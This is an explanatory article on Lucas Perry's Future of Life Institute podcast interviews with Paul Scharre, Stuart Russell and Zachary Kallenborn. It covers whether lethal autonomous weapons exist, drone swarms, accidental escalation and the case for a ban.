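# Lucas Perry's FLI Podcast interviews on lethal autonomous weapons

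## What are the episodes, and what weapons do they discuss?

A lethal autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets after launch without a further human decision. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but governments have disagreed about what the term covers and whether to ban any of them. Lucas Perry devoted two podcast episodes to the subject while he worked for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He interviewed the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre in March 2020, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell together with the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn in February 2021. Scharre and Russell seem to contradict each other about whether the weapons exist, since Scharre said that they did not yet and Russell said eleven months later that anyone with the money could buy them.

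### The people and the episodes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It describes its work as grantmaking, education, and advocacy at the United Nations, in the US government and in the institutions of the European Union. According to Long Now Boston's speaker biography, *Lucas Perry*, Perry was a project coordinator at FLI who helped organise a 2017 conference on beneficial AI and worked on a campaign to pull investment out of nuclear weapons. He hosted FLI's main podcast and its AI Alignment Podcast, which ran for 29 episodes from 2018 to 2020.

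The Future of Life Institute released *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* on 16 March 2020 as part of its alignment series. The episode runs for more than an hour and starts from Scharre's book *Army of None*. Scharre fought in Iraq and Afghanistan with the US Army's Rangers. He also led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. By 2020 he directed the technology and national security programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Perry asked him what autonomy means and where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of it. He later asked about the psychology of killing at a distance, accidental escalation, a possible arms race, and whether rules for these weapons would help people control more advanced AI.

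Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) followed on 25 February. It is longer, at about an hour and forty minutes, and narrower, since Perry discussed the weapons' riskiest features with his guests one at a time: unpredictability, escalation, proliferation, assassination, attribution, and verification. Russell is a Berkeley professor who co-wrote a standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig and formerly advised the United Nations on arms control. Kallenborn was a policy fellow at the Schar School of Policy and Government and a research affiliate of START, a consortium that studies terrorism.

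Both episodes were tied to FLI's campaign on lethal autonomous weapons. Emilia Javorsky, who led the campaign, helped draft the questions for Scharre and introduced the 2021 episode, which FLI released together with a new website on the subject. In that episode, she argued that hopes for a good future with AI were "completely toast" if the world could not agree that AI must not kill people on the basis of sensor data. Perry had opened the Scharre episode with a milder version of this argument, and Kumar (2020) presented the interview in similar terms in *FLI March, 2020 Newsletter*. But Scharre criticized a passage from FLI's own open letter and told Perry that he did not share Russell's fears about small drones that hunt people.

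Other people hosted FLI's other episodes on the subject, including a 2018 panel that featured Scharre and *Frank Sauer on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023). Perry discussed the subject again only briefly, in a May 2021 interview with the computer scientist Bart Selman.

### Autonomy and the human in the loop

Perry suggested to Scharre that autonomy is a bundle of technologies, such as computer vision and machine learning. Scharre answered that it is an attribute of both people and machines, the freedom to perform some task in some environment for some period of time. Adults have more of it than children. A thermostat has a little, because it switches the heating on and off by itself but only to maintain the temperature its owner set. A self-driving car with no steering wheel has a great deal, though the passenger still chooses the destination. On this view, a weapon's autonomy depends on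 which tasks people have handed over to it, where, and for how long, not on whether it has free will or consciousness.

Specialists describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action, like a computer that starts a backup only after the user approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, like a thermostat when somebody is home to override it. Once the resident goes out, the human is out of the loop, because nobody can correct the machine for some period.

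Scharre's main worry about the middle arrangement, with a person on the loop, was that the person might have too little time to exercise any practical control. A driver supervising Tesla's Autopilot at 70 miles an hour has to notice a fault, understand it and act before the crash, and several fatal accidents suggested to Scharre that people cannot do this.

He sorted weapons into three classes along the same lines. In semi-autonomous weapons, a person chooses the target and automation handles much of the rest. Fire-and-forget missiles, which militaries have used since the Second World War, belong in this class because a person decides what they should hit, even though nobody can call them back. Supervised autonomous weapons attack by themselves with a human on the loop. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries have them, mostly to protect ships, bases and vehicles from missiles that arrive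 too fast for anyone to approve each shot. In the 2021 episode, Perry gave the automatic turrets on aircraft carriers and Israel's Iron Dome as examples. Fully autonomous weapons search an area for some time, identify targets by programmed criteria, and attack them with the human out of the loop. Scharre's example was the Harpy, an Israeli aircraft that hunts radars.

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, apply to all three classes. They forbid deliberate attacks on civilians (the principle of distinction) and attacks whose harm to civilians is disproportionate to the military gain. They also forbid causing unnecessary suffering and protect soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight. As Scharre explained, these rules govern the effects of an attack and do not require a human to pick every target. They bind only people, since nobody can put a machine on trial for a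 war crime. Governments discuss how the rules apply to autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, so any one state can block a result. By 2020 its members had agreed that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons.

### Did the weapons exist?

Scharre said "the weapons don't exist yet" while comparing autonomous weapons with landmines. Campaigners against mines could point to a mine and to what it had done to people, and nobody could do that for autonomous weapons. Perry objected that autonomy comes in degrees and that some of it clearly existed already. Scharre conceded that he should have been more precise, went through his three classes, and named the Harpy, which belongs to the third, as an exception. He said it had been around since the 1990s and that India, Turkey, South Korea and China had bought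 it. His considered claim was therefore that fully autonomous weapons were rare.

The Russian ambassador to the Geneva talks had recently said that lethal autonomous weapons were 20 or 30 years away. Russell answered by listing products: the Harpy, "also called the Harop", the smaller Mini Harpy, and a Turkish drone, the Kargu. Javorsky made the broader claim in her introduction that existing systems could select and target humans without human control.

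Some of this gap is due to differing definitions, though Russell's own definition does not help his case. He took it from the UN discussions, and it covers weapons that locate, select and engage *human* targets without supervision. Russell said the Harpy met all the criteria, but it targets radars, so on a strict reading it does not, even though people nearby may well die. Scharre's third class is not limited to human targets. Neither is the definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in an August 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. There the ICRC described autonomous weapons as already in use, mostly against military objects, away from civilians and under close human supervision. Kallenborn used the term more broadly still, observing that even a landmine is autonomous in a crude sense. His modern example was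 the SGR-A1, a South Korean gun turret that can select and engage people.

The choice of definition affects how dangerous existing weapons look. Kallenborn later told The Verge that a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

The remaining disagreement is factual, and "exist" can mean several things: that a firm sells a weapon with an autonomous mode, that an army owns it, or that a crew has switched that mode on in combat. The makers' own texts are relevant to the first. All four products are loitering munitions, expendable aircraft that circle over an area until they dive into a target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes three of them and describes them in *HARPY* (2025), *HAROP* (2025) and *MINI HARPY* (2025). The Turkish firm STM describes the fourth on its product page, *KARGU*.

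| Weapon | What it attacks | Who approves the attack, by the maker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radars | Nobody after launch; "fully autonomous" |
| Harop | Tanks, air defences, command posts, uncrewed vessels | A remote operator, who can abort |
| Mini Harpy | Fixed and moving targets "of all types" | An operator, or nobody if the buyer takes the autonomous option |
| Kargu | Vehicles and people | An operator |

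Russell had treated two weapons, the Harpy and the Harop, as one. The mistake is easy to make, because the Harop is sometimes called "Harpy-2" and some analysts describe it as autonomous, as Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of 24 such weapons. They think it may be technically able to strike without a human assessment. But the difference matters for the one attack Russell cited. He said that Azerbaijan had used a version of the weapon to blow up a school bus, and that people still disputed why. Bode and Watts describe what seems to be the same strike, in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. Armenia's defence ministry said that a Harop had hit a bus and killed seven military volunteers. A Harop operator normally picks the target from a video image, so the case is poor evidence that a weapon selected a bus autonomously. Bode and Watts consider it unclear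 whether any army has fielded even the Harpy in an autonomous mode, although IAI credits it with more than 40 years of operational experience.

Russell was right on the main point about the Mini Harpy. IAI offers it with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option", and because it carries cameras as well as a radar seeker, it can attack targets that emit no signal. But he described a model-sized craft with a wingspan of two feet at most, and the Mini Harpy is much larger, weighing 50 kilograms according to IAI.

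The Kargu is harder to judge. STM did advertise autonomy at the time of the interview. Its marketing text in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) lists "both autonomous and manual modes" and onboard machine learning. Bode and Watts also quote a 2018 promotional film that advertised an autonomous hit, but the operator in the film first enters the target's coordinates, which is much more modest than sending a drone out to look for people. They cite press reports for the face recognition that Russell mentioned.

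The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) came out less than two weeks after the episode. It described an offensive by Libyan government forces that began on 27 March 2020, eleven days after FLI had published the Scharre interview. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not state that the Kargu had flown in an autonomous mode or that it had killed anyone, though several publications tentatively announced the first autonomous killings in war. Kallenborn thought the text heavily implied that the attack had used machine learning. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical. He said that the drone could be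 used autonomously but nobody outside knew whether it had been, and that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles.

STM denied any autonomous strike and rewrote its advertising. The firm now describes the Kargu's navigation as "fully autonomous" and says that the operator performs the whole strike. Bode and Watts judge that the drone itself probably did not change. That seems plausible, since STM still advertises target recognition, along with swarms of Kargus that classify objects, track them and rank targets among themselves. The drone is in service with Turkish and foreign forces. As Kallenborn told The Verge, a Kargu looks the same in autonomous and manual use, so its presence on a battlefield is little evidence of how it was used.

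Newer evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where the use of drones with AI guidance is growing and jamming may lose its effect on them, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). If a person picks the target and software only steers the last stretch, such a drone is still semi-autonomous in Scharre's terms. Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), makes a stronger claim about Ukraine's forces in its headline. One user in the report praises software that spots a target from a kilometre away and frames it in a small square on the screen before the person has seen it. The square is still an aid to a human, so this example does not fully support the headline. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield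 incentives will end human targeting completely, which implies that humans still do some of it.

The most specific allegation concerns Russia. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times, Ukrainian investigators believe wreckage from this and other attacks allows them to prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The investigators work for one side in the war and are inferring from debris how the target was chosen. If they are right, the drone was a weapon of Scharre's third class used in combat, although Russell's definition might still exclude it because it was apparently heading for a petrol station. In March 2020,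 a little over six years before the Zaporizhzhia attack, Scharre had estimated that such weapons were five to 15 years away.

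## How could these weapons cause mass killing or start a war by accident?

A single autonomous drone does no more damage than a piloted one with the same explosive, but Russell feared attacks by hundreds of thousands of them. In the 2021 Future of Life Institute episode, he worried more about weapons that do exactly what their owner wants than about accidental harm to civilians, which he considered a real problem but expected to shrink as the software improved.

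### From one drone to a hundred thousand

Russell's argument starts with the number of people each attack requires. He had heard that a large remotely piloted military drone can take up to 15, counting launch and maintenance as well as targeting. An autonomous weapon needs nobody to supervise the individual attack, so an owner can launch a thousand times as many attacks by buying a thousand times as many weapons, without a matching increase in operators. Computer scientists call this property scalability. Once machines make the decision to kill, Russell told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, "you can have as much death as you want". He usually compares this with Google, which answers billions of queries by adding computers, not staff.

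A weapon that carries no crew can be much smaller and cheaper than a tank or a helicopter. In a 2022 article, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell speculated that a shipping container could eventually hold a million such weapons. Their owner could program them to kill only people of a certain age, sex or ethnic group, and the attack would leave buildings standing. He concluded that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction.

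By the same logic, autonomy adds little to a small attack. Russell told Crowder that anyone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who would do the job better for now, and that pilots become impractical only when there are tens of thousands of drones. The war in Ukraine complicates that last claim, because a country at war can evidently find a lot of pilots. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Scharre said that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines and that people flew most of them remotely.

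Autonomy would therefore make the most difference to an attacker who has money but few willing people, such as a government that attacks its own population. Scharre raised this case with Perry in 2020. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, as some did when the Eastern Bloc fell, although Chinese troops did fire at Tiananmen Square. Weapons that need no soldiers would remove that check on dictators.

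Even with scalable weapons, an attacker still has to buy, store, move and launch them, preferably without being noticed. Russell's argument shows that the attack itself needs few people. Most of his dispute with Scharre was about a separate question, whether anyone hostile could get a hundred thousand weapons in the first place.

### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He was talking about swarms in the strict sense, drones that share information and act together, which Russell's hundred thousand drones need not do. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons can all do enormous harm that their users cannot control very well. A change of wind, for example, can carry a chemical agent from soldiers to civilians. A big swarm would do harm through its numbers and would be hard to control because people cannot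 keep track of it. Nobody can watch 50 drones in a battle, where the enemy is hiding and everything moves, the way a security guard can watch 50 screens of empty corridors. Larger swarms therefore push armies towards more autonomy.

He also thought that communication between the drones would make their mistakes worse, because one drone could pass its error to all the others. To use invented numbers, suppose 10,000 drones each make one decision, with a 0.1% chance of getting it wrong. If the errors are independent, about 10 drones will be wrong on an average mission, and more than 20 will be wrong on fewer than one mission in 500. Now suppose one drone decides and the other 9,999 copy it without checking. The average is still 10 errors per mission, but all 10,000 drones make the same mistake on one mission in 1,000 and none do on the rest. An army that ran 200 trials of this second swarm would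 have roughly an 80% chance of seeing no errors. Real swarms would presumably fall between these extremes.

Kallenborn also said that a swarm's behaviour could emerge from simple rules, as the complicated flocking of starlings does. Each drone might then read its surroundings correctly while the swarm as a whole still reached a bad conclusion.

He also claimed that armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because the agents could blow back on their own troops or drift into towns, and that armies would lose one reason to abstain if autonomous weapons delivered the agents more precisely. This is compatible with his complaint that swarms are hard to control, because a swarm might reach a chosen place very accurately and still be bad at telling who is there.

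The claim is still a guess about what armies would want. Kallenborn pointed to the Novichok poisonings in Britain as a sign that the norm against chemical weapons was fraying, but he gave no example of an army reconsidering chemical weapons because of drones. Russell recalled another reason for giving up biological weapons, one that autonomy would not change. American scientists had warned that the weapons were cheap and would spread to the country's enemies, which helped persuade President Nixon to renounce them in 1969.

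Critics told Kallenborn that only nuclear weapons deserve the name "weapons of mass destruction". He agreed that no swarm would match the largest hydrogen bombs and that nuclear weapons should remain the greater concern, though he said a million drones might do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also agreed that politicians had abused the term, notably before the Iraq War. But he rejected the view that it can only ever cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, citing the original UN definition, which he tentatively dated to 1954.

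The definition dates from 1948, when a UN commission on conventional arms listed atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and added any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. Kallenborn was right that the list is open, but the test for new entries is destructive effect, not poor control, which was the second half of his argument. Russell suggested that a swarm could hold a city the size of New York under threat after killing only a small fraction of its people. That would be coercion more than destruction, so it fits the UN wording less well than a massacre would.

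Nobody had demonstrated a swarm anywhere near that size. Russell knew of displays with between 50 and about 250 drones, all using fairly simple tactics. Kallenborn's best example was Perdix, an American test in 2015 or 2016 in which he remembered an F/A-18 fighter releasing 103 drones. The Pentagon's January 2017 announcement gives the same number but says that three fighters were used and that the test took place in October 2016. Kallenborn stressed that MIT students had designed the drone, which suggested to him that swarms do not need a huge secret project. However, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory later adapted the students' design for military use.

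He also cited, from memory, a study by students at the Naval Postgraduate School. In their mathematical model of an eight-drone attack on a US destroyer, about four drones typically got through the ship's defences. Because the attack involved only eight aircraft, some of them military loitering munitions, the study is better evidence of the vulnerability of expensive ships than of the risk of mass killing.

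The fighting in Ukraine has produced huge numbers of drones but no swarms on this scale. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that most of the drones there do not cooperate at all. He said ten thousand drones that each look for a target are very different from ten thousand that attack from several directions at once and adapt to the enemy together. He expects drones to start cooperating in this way over the next several decades. Russell estimated in 2017, and again in 2021, that building mass swarm weapons would take less than two years. He was assuming a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, so the slower pace since then does not refute his estimate. It does suggest that no country has wanted such weapons enough to start a crash programme, at least in public.

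### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Russell had tried to illustrate scalability with *Slaughterbots*, a short film that FLI funded and that premiered at the CCW talks in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Russell recalled that many of his AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real, although all the drones are computer graphics. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction.

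Scharre called it science fiction too. He replied a month later in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. The film was effective propaganda, he wrote in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), but it failed as an argument for a ban. (CNAS is his think tank, the Center for a New American Security.) He accepted that the technology was feasible and objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

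- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody has an effective defence against them;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists are able to carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and catch small drones, and even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. But he admitted that nobody could prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

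Russell and three co-authors, among them FLI's Max Tegmark, answered point by point in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and they thought the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's dismissal of a ban. In the interview with Crowder, Russell had said he knew of no effective countermeasure to the drones, though he did not vouch for the fictional executive's boast that nothing could stop them. He said the US Navy had a laser, but it could bring down only one fairly large drone at a time. Manufacturers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses, and defensive swarms would have to be stationed almost everywhere an attack might come.

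In his final reply in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre attributed the disagreement to politics and institutions as much as to engineering. Irregular forces had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. Scharre predicted that such attacks would grow and that the drones would eventually cooperate, but he did not think such groups were likely ever to reach the scale of mass destruction.

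By 2021 Russell and Scharre agreed about small attacks. Russell told Perry that nothing would stop people from making autonomous weapons by the dozen, and he expected terrorist attacks with them to kill perhaps ten times as many people as a typical truck bomb. Destroying a whole city or ethnic group would take industrial production. Russell was sure that mass-produced weapons would leak into private hands, as he estimated 75 million Kalashnikov rifles had. But Scharre trusted governments to keep military-grade weapons under control.

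Kallenborn found Scharre's counterarguments unconvincing but shared some of his doubts about proliferation. He thought cheap quadcopters would spread, but that swarms of advanced vehicles would probably stay with the stronger militaries. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, which failed to make a working biological weapon despite having roughly a billion dollars. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was botulinum toxin and was unharmed. Russell replied that several companies already sell autonomous weapons, while none sells biological ones.

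The war in Ukraine has since tested some of these defences. A Ukrainian drone instructor quoted in Schneier's *The Future of Drone Warfare* says that it is almost impossible to shoot down a small attack drone and that "only a net can help". That partly supports the case for chicken wire, although a net over a building doesn't protect a crowd in the open. The instructor expects European cities to need nets over at least their government buildings. Kallenborn pointed out in 2021 that jamming gives armies a reason to build drones that need no signal. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* recommends using jamming, barriers and interception together, much like the layered defences Scharre had in mind.

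*Drones*, a 2024 post on the technology blog DSHR, estimates that the war in Ukraine has cut the cost of a precise strike by a factor of 10 to 100, which puts it within reach of armed groups and even individuals. The post also acknowledges that Ukraine had not yet produced "slaughterbots". Scharre's first assumption looks less far-fetched than it did in 2017, since governments now buy small explosive drones in huge numbers, though as ordinary battlefield weapons. His forecast that terrorists would not reach the scale of mass destruction still stands.

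### How an accident could escalate

Scharre attributed the risk of accidental escalation to unreliable machines. Many AI systems perform well in familiar conditions but much worse when those conditions change slightly. Car companies can look for such weaknesses on real roads, and he said Waymo also simulates 10 million miles of driving a day. An army can't test its weapons on the battlefield of the next war, and it doesn't know what conditions to simulate. It also faces an enemy who tries to trick its weapons, a problem self-driving cars generally don't have with pedestrians.

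A weapon that malfunctions may attack nothing, but if it shoots down another country's aircraft in a tense period, its owner has to convince an angry government that the attack was an accident. Even if that government believes the explanation, it may feel that it must respond for the sake of pride or deterrence. Scharre compared this with the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, which a person had ordered. Iran responded with ballistic missiles. He doubted that one malfunction would cause a war, but it could make a crisis much harder to defuse.

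Russell described a faster route, which could begin in peacetime. A government fears that an enemy could destroy most of its forces before anyone can wake the responsible official, so it lets machines respond to attacks. Its system mistakes something harmless for an attack and fires. The other country's system correctly detects a real attack and fires back. Only the first machine has made an error, so a more accurate machine on the other side would not help.

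Cold War false alarms are the main evidence for this danger, and Scharre described the best known to 80,000 Hours. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Radar operators saw nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. Scharre argued that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model might also take the stakes into account and flag five missiles as odd. Her objection is a fair reply to the claim that machines can only follow fixed rules. But Petrov also had a few minutes and a second source to check, and a system built to respond faster than people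 can may not have either.

Speed matters far more in that interview than in Scharre's conversation with Perry. Scharre compares future combat to stock trading, where algorithms react within milliseconds and have caused sudden "flash crashes". Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can halt a war this way, so he fears a "flash war" that escalates before people understand it. Armies might not want to take the risk, but he quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if competitors' machines made bad decisions faster.

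For now, the argument that a flash war could happen rests on analogy. Navies and armies have had automatic air defences since the 1980s but have seldom used the automatic modes in combat. American Patriot batteries hit friendly forces in 2003. Those accidents are good evidence that automated defences can misidentify targets, but they show little about how two hostile systems would react to each other. The war in Ukraine has not tested the idea either, because people still fly most of the drones there.

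Kallenborn was more interested in which countries might be drawn into a war. A drone that killed a visiting leader by mistake could set off a chain of events like the one that followed the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. He had also read reports, which he could not confirm, that Turkish personnel were flying Azerbaijan's drones in its war with Armenia. If Armenia had struck their control station, it would have killed Turks and might have brought Turkey into the war. He also suspected that once machines do most of the fighting, the few remaining human controllers become the most valuable targets. Their government would move them somewhere safe at home, which would give the enemy a reason to strike the homeland. The last two risks arise because people still control the drones, so they are reasons to worry about drone warfare in general, and fully autonomous weapons might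 even reduce them.

### Would war become easier to enter?

Perry suggested that leaders would go to war more readily if they were risking machines instead of soldiers. Kallenborn had never found this very persuasive. He mentioned a recent study, without naming it, in which states that used drones tended to be more careful. He also said that military planners think constantly about how far each step might escalate a conflict. He accepted Perry's summary that autonomous weapons raise the risk of accidental escalation but have little effect on the risk of deliberate escalation.

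Russell agreed with Kallenborn that it was too simple to say that these weapons lower the threshold for war, since war is "a whole continuum of activities". His counterexample was the American drone campaign in Pakistan. The United States would never have sent troops there, so drones had made the campaign possible, but it had not grown into a war because Pakistan's government unofficially tolerated it. Another government might have retaliated against the American homeland. Drones also let a country reduce its operations quietly, whereas dead soldiers make retreat embarrassing.

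The example concerns remotely piloted drones. It supports the claim that states will use force in more places if they can do so without risking their own people, which is narrower than Perry's claim. A limited campaign can still grow. Russell pointed out in 2022 that deaths in a conflict with autonomous weapons could rise smoothly from ten to a hundred thousand, with no obvious point at which everyone would recognise a catastrophe. The first use of a nuclear weapon would be such a point. The essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* also warns that these weapons may have a much lower threshold for first use.

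None of the three guests believed that robots would fight wars among themselves and spare everyone else. Russell said that if that were possible, countries could just as well settle their disputes with a game of baseball. But a country that lost the game would not let the winner enslave its people, and it would surrender only when it could no longer bear the losses. Scharre similarly told 80,000 Hours that people will probably have to suffer and die before a war can end, however many machines are fighting it.

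## Are the laws of war enough, or is a ban needed?

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and forbid much of what people fear from them. Scharre thinks the question of whether those laws are enough is close to the center of the debate. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020), he laid out arguments for and against a new treaty without taking a side. He told Perry that he was not claiming existing law was inadequate, but wanted to fairly represent people who do. The positions he described are therefore easy to mistake for his own. He argued much more firmly that people must answer for what weapons do, and that rules should start from this responsibility.

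### The case against a new treaty

Governments that oppose a treaty often call it redundant because a weapon that attacked civilians indiscriminately would already violate existing law. Scharre reported this argument without endorsing it. It is a reasonable reply to people who fear indiscriminate weapons, but it does not answer those who object to a machine choosing even a lawful target, because existing law does not forbid that.

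Since the law governs effects, some people conclude that how an attacker picks targets doesn't matter. They argue that if autonomous weapons someday hit fewer civilians than human soldiers do, armies should use them, just as people should use self-driving cars once the cars prevent accidents. In 2020 Scharre called this "one school of thought". When people told him that autonomous weapons would make war more humane, he often wondered whether they had ever used a computer.

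He has since warmed to part of the argument. He told 80,000 Hours that there was a "super strong" case that military AI could reduce suffering. In the Second World War, air forces devastated whole cities because they could not reliably hit a single bridge or factory. Guided bombs could hit such targets, which led some Americans to expect no civilian deaths at all from drone strikes. This history is good evidence that precise weapons spare civilians when an army wants to spare them. It is weaker evidence that autonomous weapons would, because people chose the targets of those bombs, and a machine that chooses its own targets can accurately hit the wrong person.

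Scharre draws a similar distinction. Software may become better than people at telling whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake, since engineers can collect pictures and check the answers. It is much harder to tell whether the man is an enemy fighter. In some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, while a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. Scharre faced such a decision in Afghanistan, when he had his sniper rifle ready and could not tell whether a man below him was reporting the patrol by radio. When the man started to sing, Scharre decided he was only a goatherd and left.

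In the 2021 Future of Life Institute episode, Russell told Perry that many people see a moral obligation to build weapons that reduce harm to civilians. His own objection was that anyone who can build such weapons can also build careless ones and use them against civilians on purpose. The two arguments are compatible, because autonomy could make one army's strikes more accurate and still increase the number of civilians killed worldwide.

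### Would armies follow the rules?

Supporters of a ban point to landmines. An army can lay mines lawfully if it marks and records the minefields so that someone can clear them later. In practice, many countries scattered mines from the air, and millions stayed in the ground after the fighting. Campaigners then won the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines for the countries that join it. Supporters argue that even if someone can describe an acceptable use of an autonomous weapon, armies that have the weapon will likewise neglect the precautions. Scharre called this "a pretty reasonable and defensible argument", though he did not adopt it.

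Scharre later gave the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, an example that supports this point. Unrestricted submarine warfare caused much concern after the First World War, yet the United States declared it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He warned that limits on military AI could give way just as quickly. He now considers it clear that armies can use autonomous weapons lawfully, but he doubts whether they will. That depends on how difficult lawful use is and how much a government cares about civilians.

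The comparison with landmines is imperfect. Mines are especially harmful because they can kill people decades after a war, and a drone that flies for an hour poses much less of that danger. Scharre also thinks AI is too widely available for anyone to take it away from armies.

Politics has also changed since the campaign against mines succeeded in the years after the Cold War. Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed how governments see mines, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the Ottawa Convention. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to deny Ukrainians a weapon that might help them needs a very strong case.

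### Who should bear the burden of killing?

Scharre described another argument that one could make for a treaty, which would hold even if the machines made no mistakes. On this view, a person should weigh the value of a life before taking it, even an enemy soldier's. Perhaps the law doesn't mention this only because everyone used to assume that humans would make the choice. If armies left that choice to machines, they might lose a restraint on the worst violence.

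He replied that it harms soldiers. Those who kill can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something they feel was wrong. Some turn to drugs or alcohol, lose their families, or kill themselves. A democracy decides as a whole to go to war, but only a small part of its population fights. Anyone who wants humans to remain responsible for killing is therefore asking a few young people to bear the trauma for everyone else.

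Scharre asked what it would reveal about a society if it fought a war and nobody slept uneasily afterwards. He admitted that he had no easy answer, and he did not conclude that machines should take over. In the 80,000 Hours interview he made almost the same argument, but took the position that it is important for humans to bear some moral responsibility for killing, although the burden falls unfairly.

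Perry was already on that side in 2020. He feared that taking people out of the decision would remove a human quality that sometimes leads them to depart from the laws of war, and he thought doing so could be the best choice. Nobody yet knew how to train a machine in everything that people value. His point is strongest when applied to mercy, which is usually legal because the laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but don't generally require them to. A weapon programmed only to stay within the legal limits would attack every lawful target it was sent to find.

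But Scharre doubted that human killing is usually so thoughtful. No committee sits down to discuss whether each enemy needs to die, he said, and there is a lot of dehumanisation on the battlefield. He thought many objections to autonomous weapons were really objections to war. This is a fair answer to the complaint that machines would kill without reflection, since people often do too, but it doesn't address Russell's fear of mass attacks that need hardly any people, because that danger comes from the weapons themselves.

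Perry also worried that machines would sanitise war. He imagined a weapon that could delete people, and suggested that humans may need to experience the carnage of war to tire of it. Scharre agreed that the people who carry out an attack should get an accurate picture of its results, and that psychological distance might make large attacks easier. But he suspected that making war more horrible would just produce more horrible wars. He said that no army has ever looked for a fair fight, and that he had often heard philosophers, but rarely anyone who had been at risk, say that fighters should have "skin in the game".

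Scharre continued that if distance were the problem, hand-to-hand combat should be the best kind of war. As evidence against this, he mentioned the atrocities in Rwanda and Cambodia, and killings with machetes and garden tools. These examples show that closeness doesn't prevent atrocities, but they don't show that distance has no effect. Neither man cited a study measuring such an effect. Perry asked whether experience of war makes veterans less willing to support another, and Scharre said he didn't know.

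### Rules that start from people

Participants in early international discussions tried to base rules on what the technology could do. Scharre thought any such rules might look wrong in 10 or 20 years because AI was changing so fast. Governments might ban something that would have saved civilians, or permit something that turned out to be dangerous.

Scharre's example was poison gas. Early bans covered gas fired in artillery shells but not gas released from canisters, and in the First World War German troops set out canisters and opened the valves. Scharre called this the first use of gas in the war. The chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915 was the first large lethal gas attack, but Germany had already fired shells filled with irritants. The example shows how a technical definition can leave a loophole. But both sides later fired poison gas shells, which the bans did cover, so better drafting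 alone would not have saved the bans.

Scharre preferred to ask which decisions people should make even if machines could make all of them. The law is a starting point, because no court can try a machine and so a person must always answer for whether an attack was lawful. He left open how much control that person needs. Presumably a commander cannot answer for an attack without knowing roughly what the weapon will hit, where it will search and for how long.

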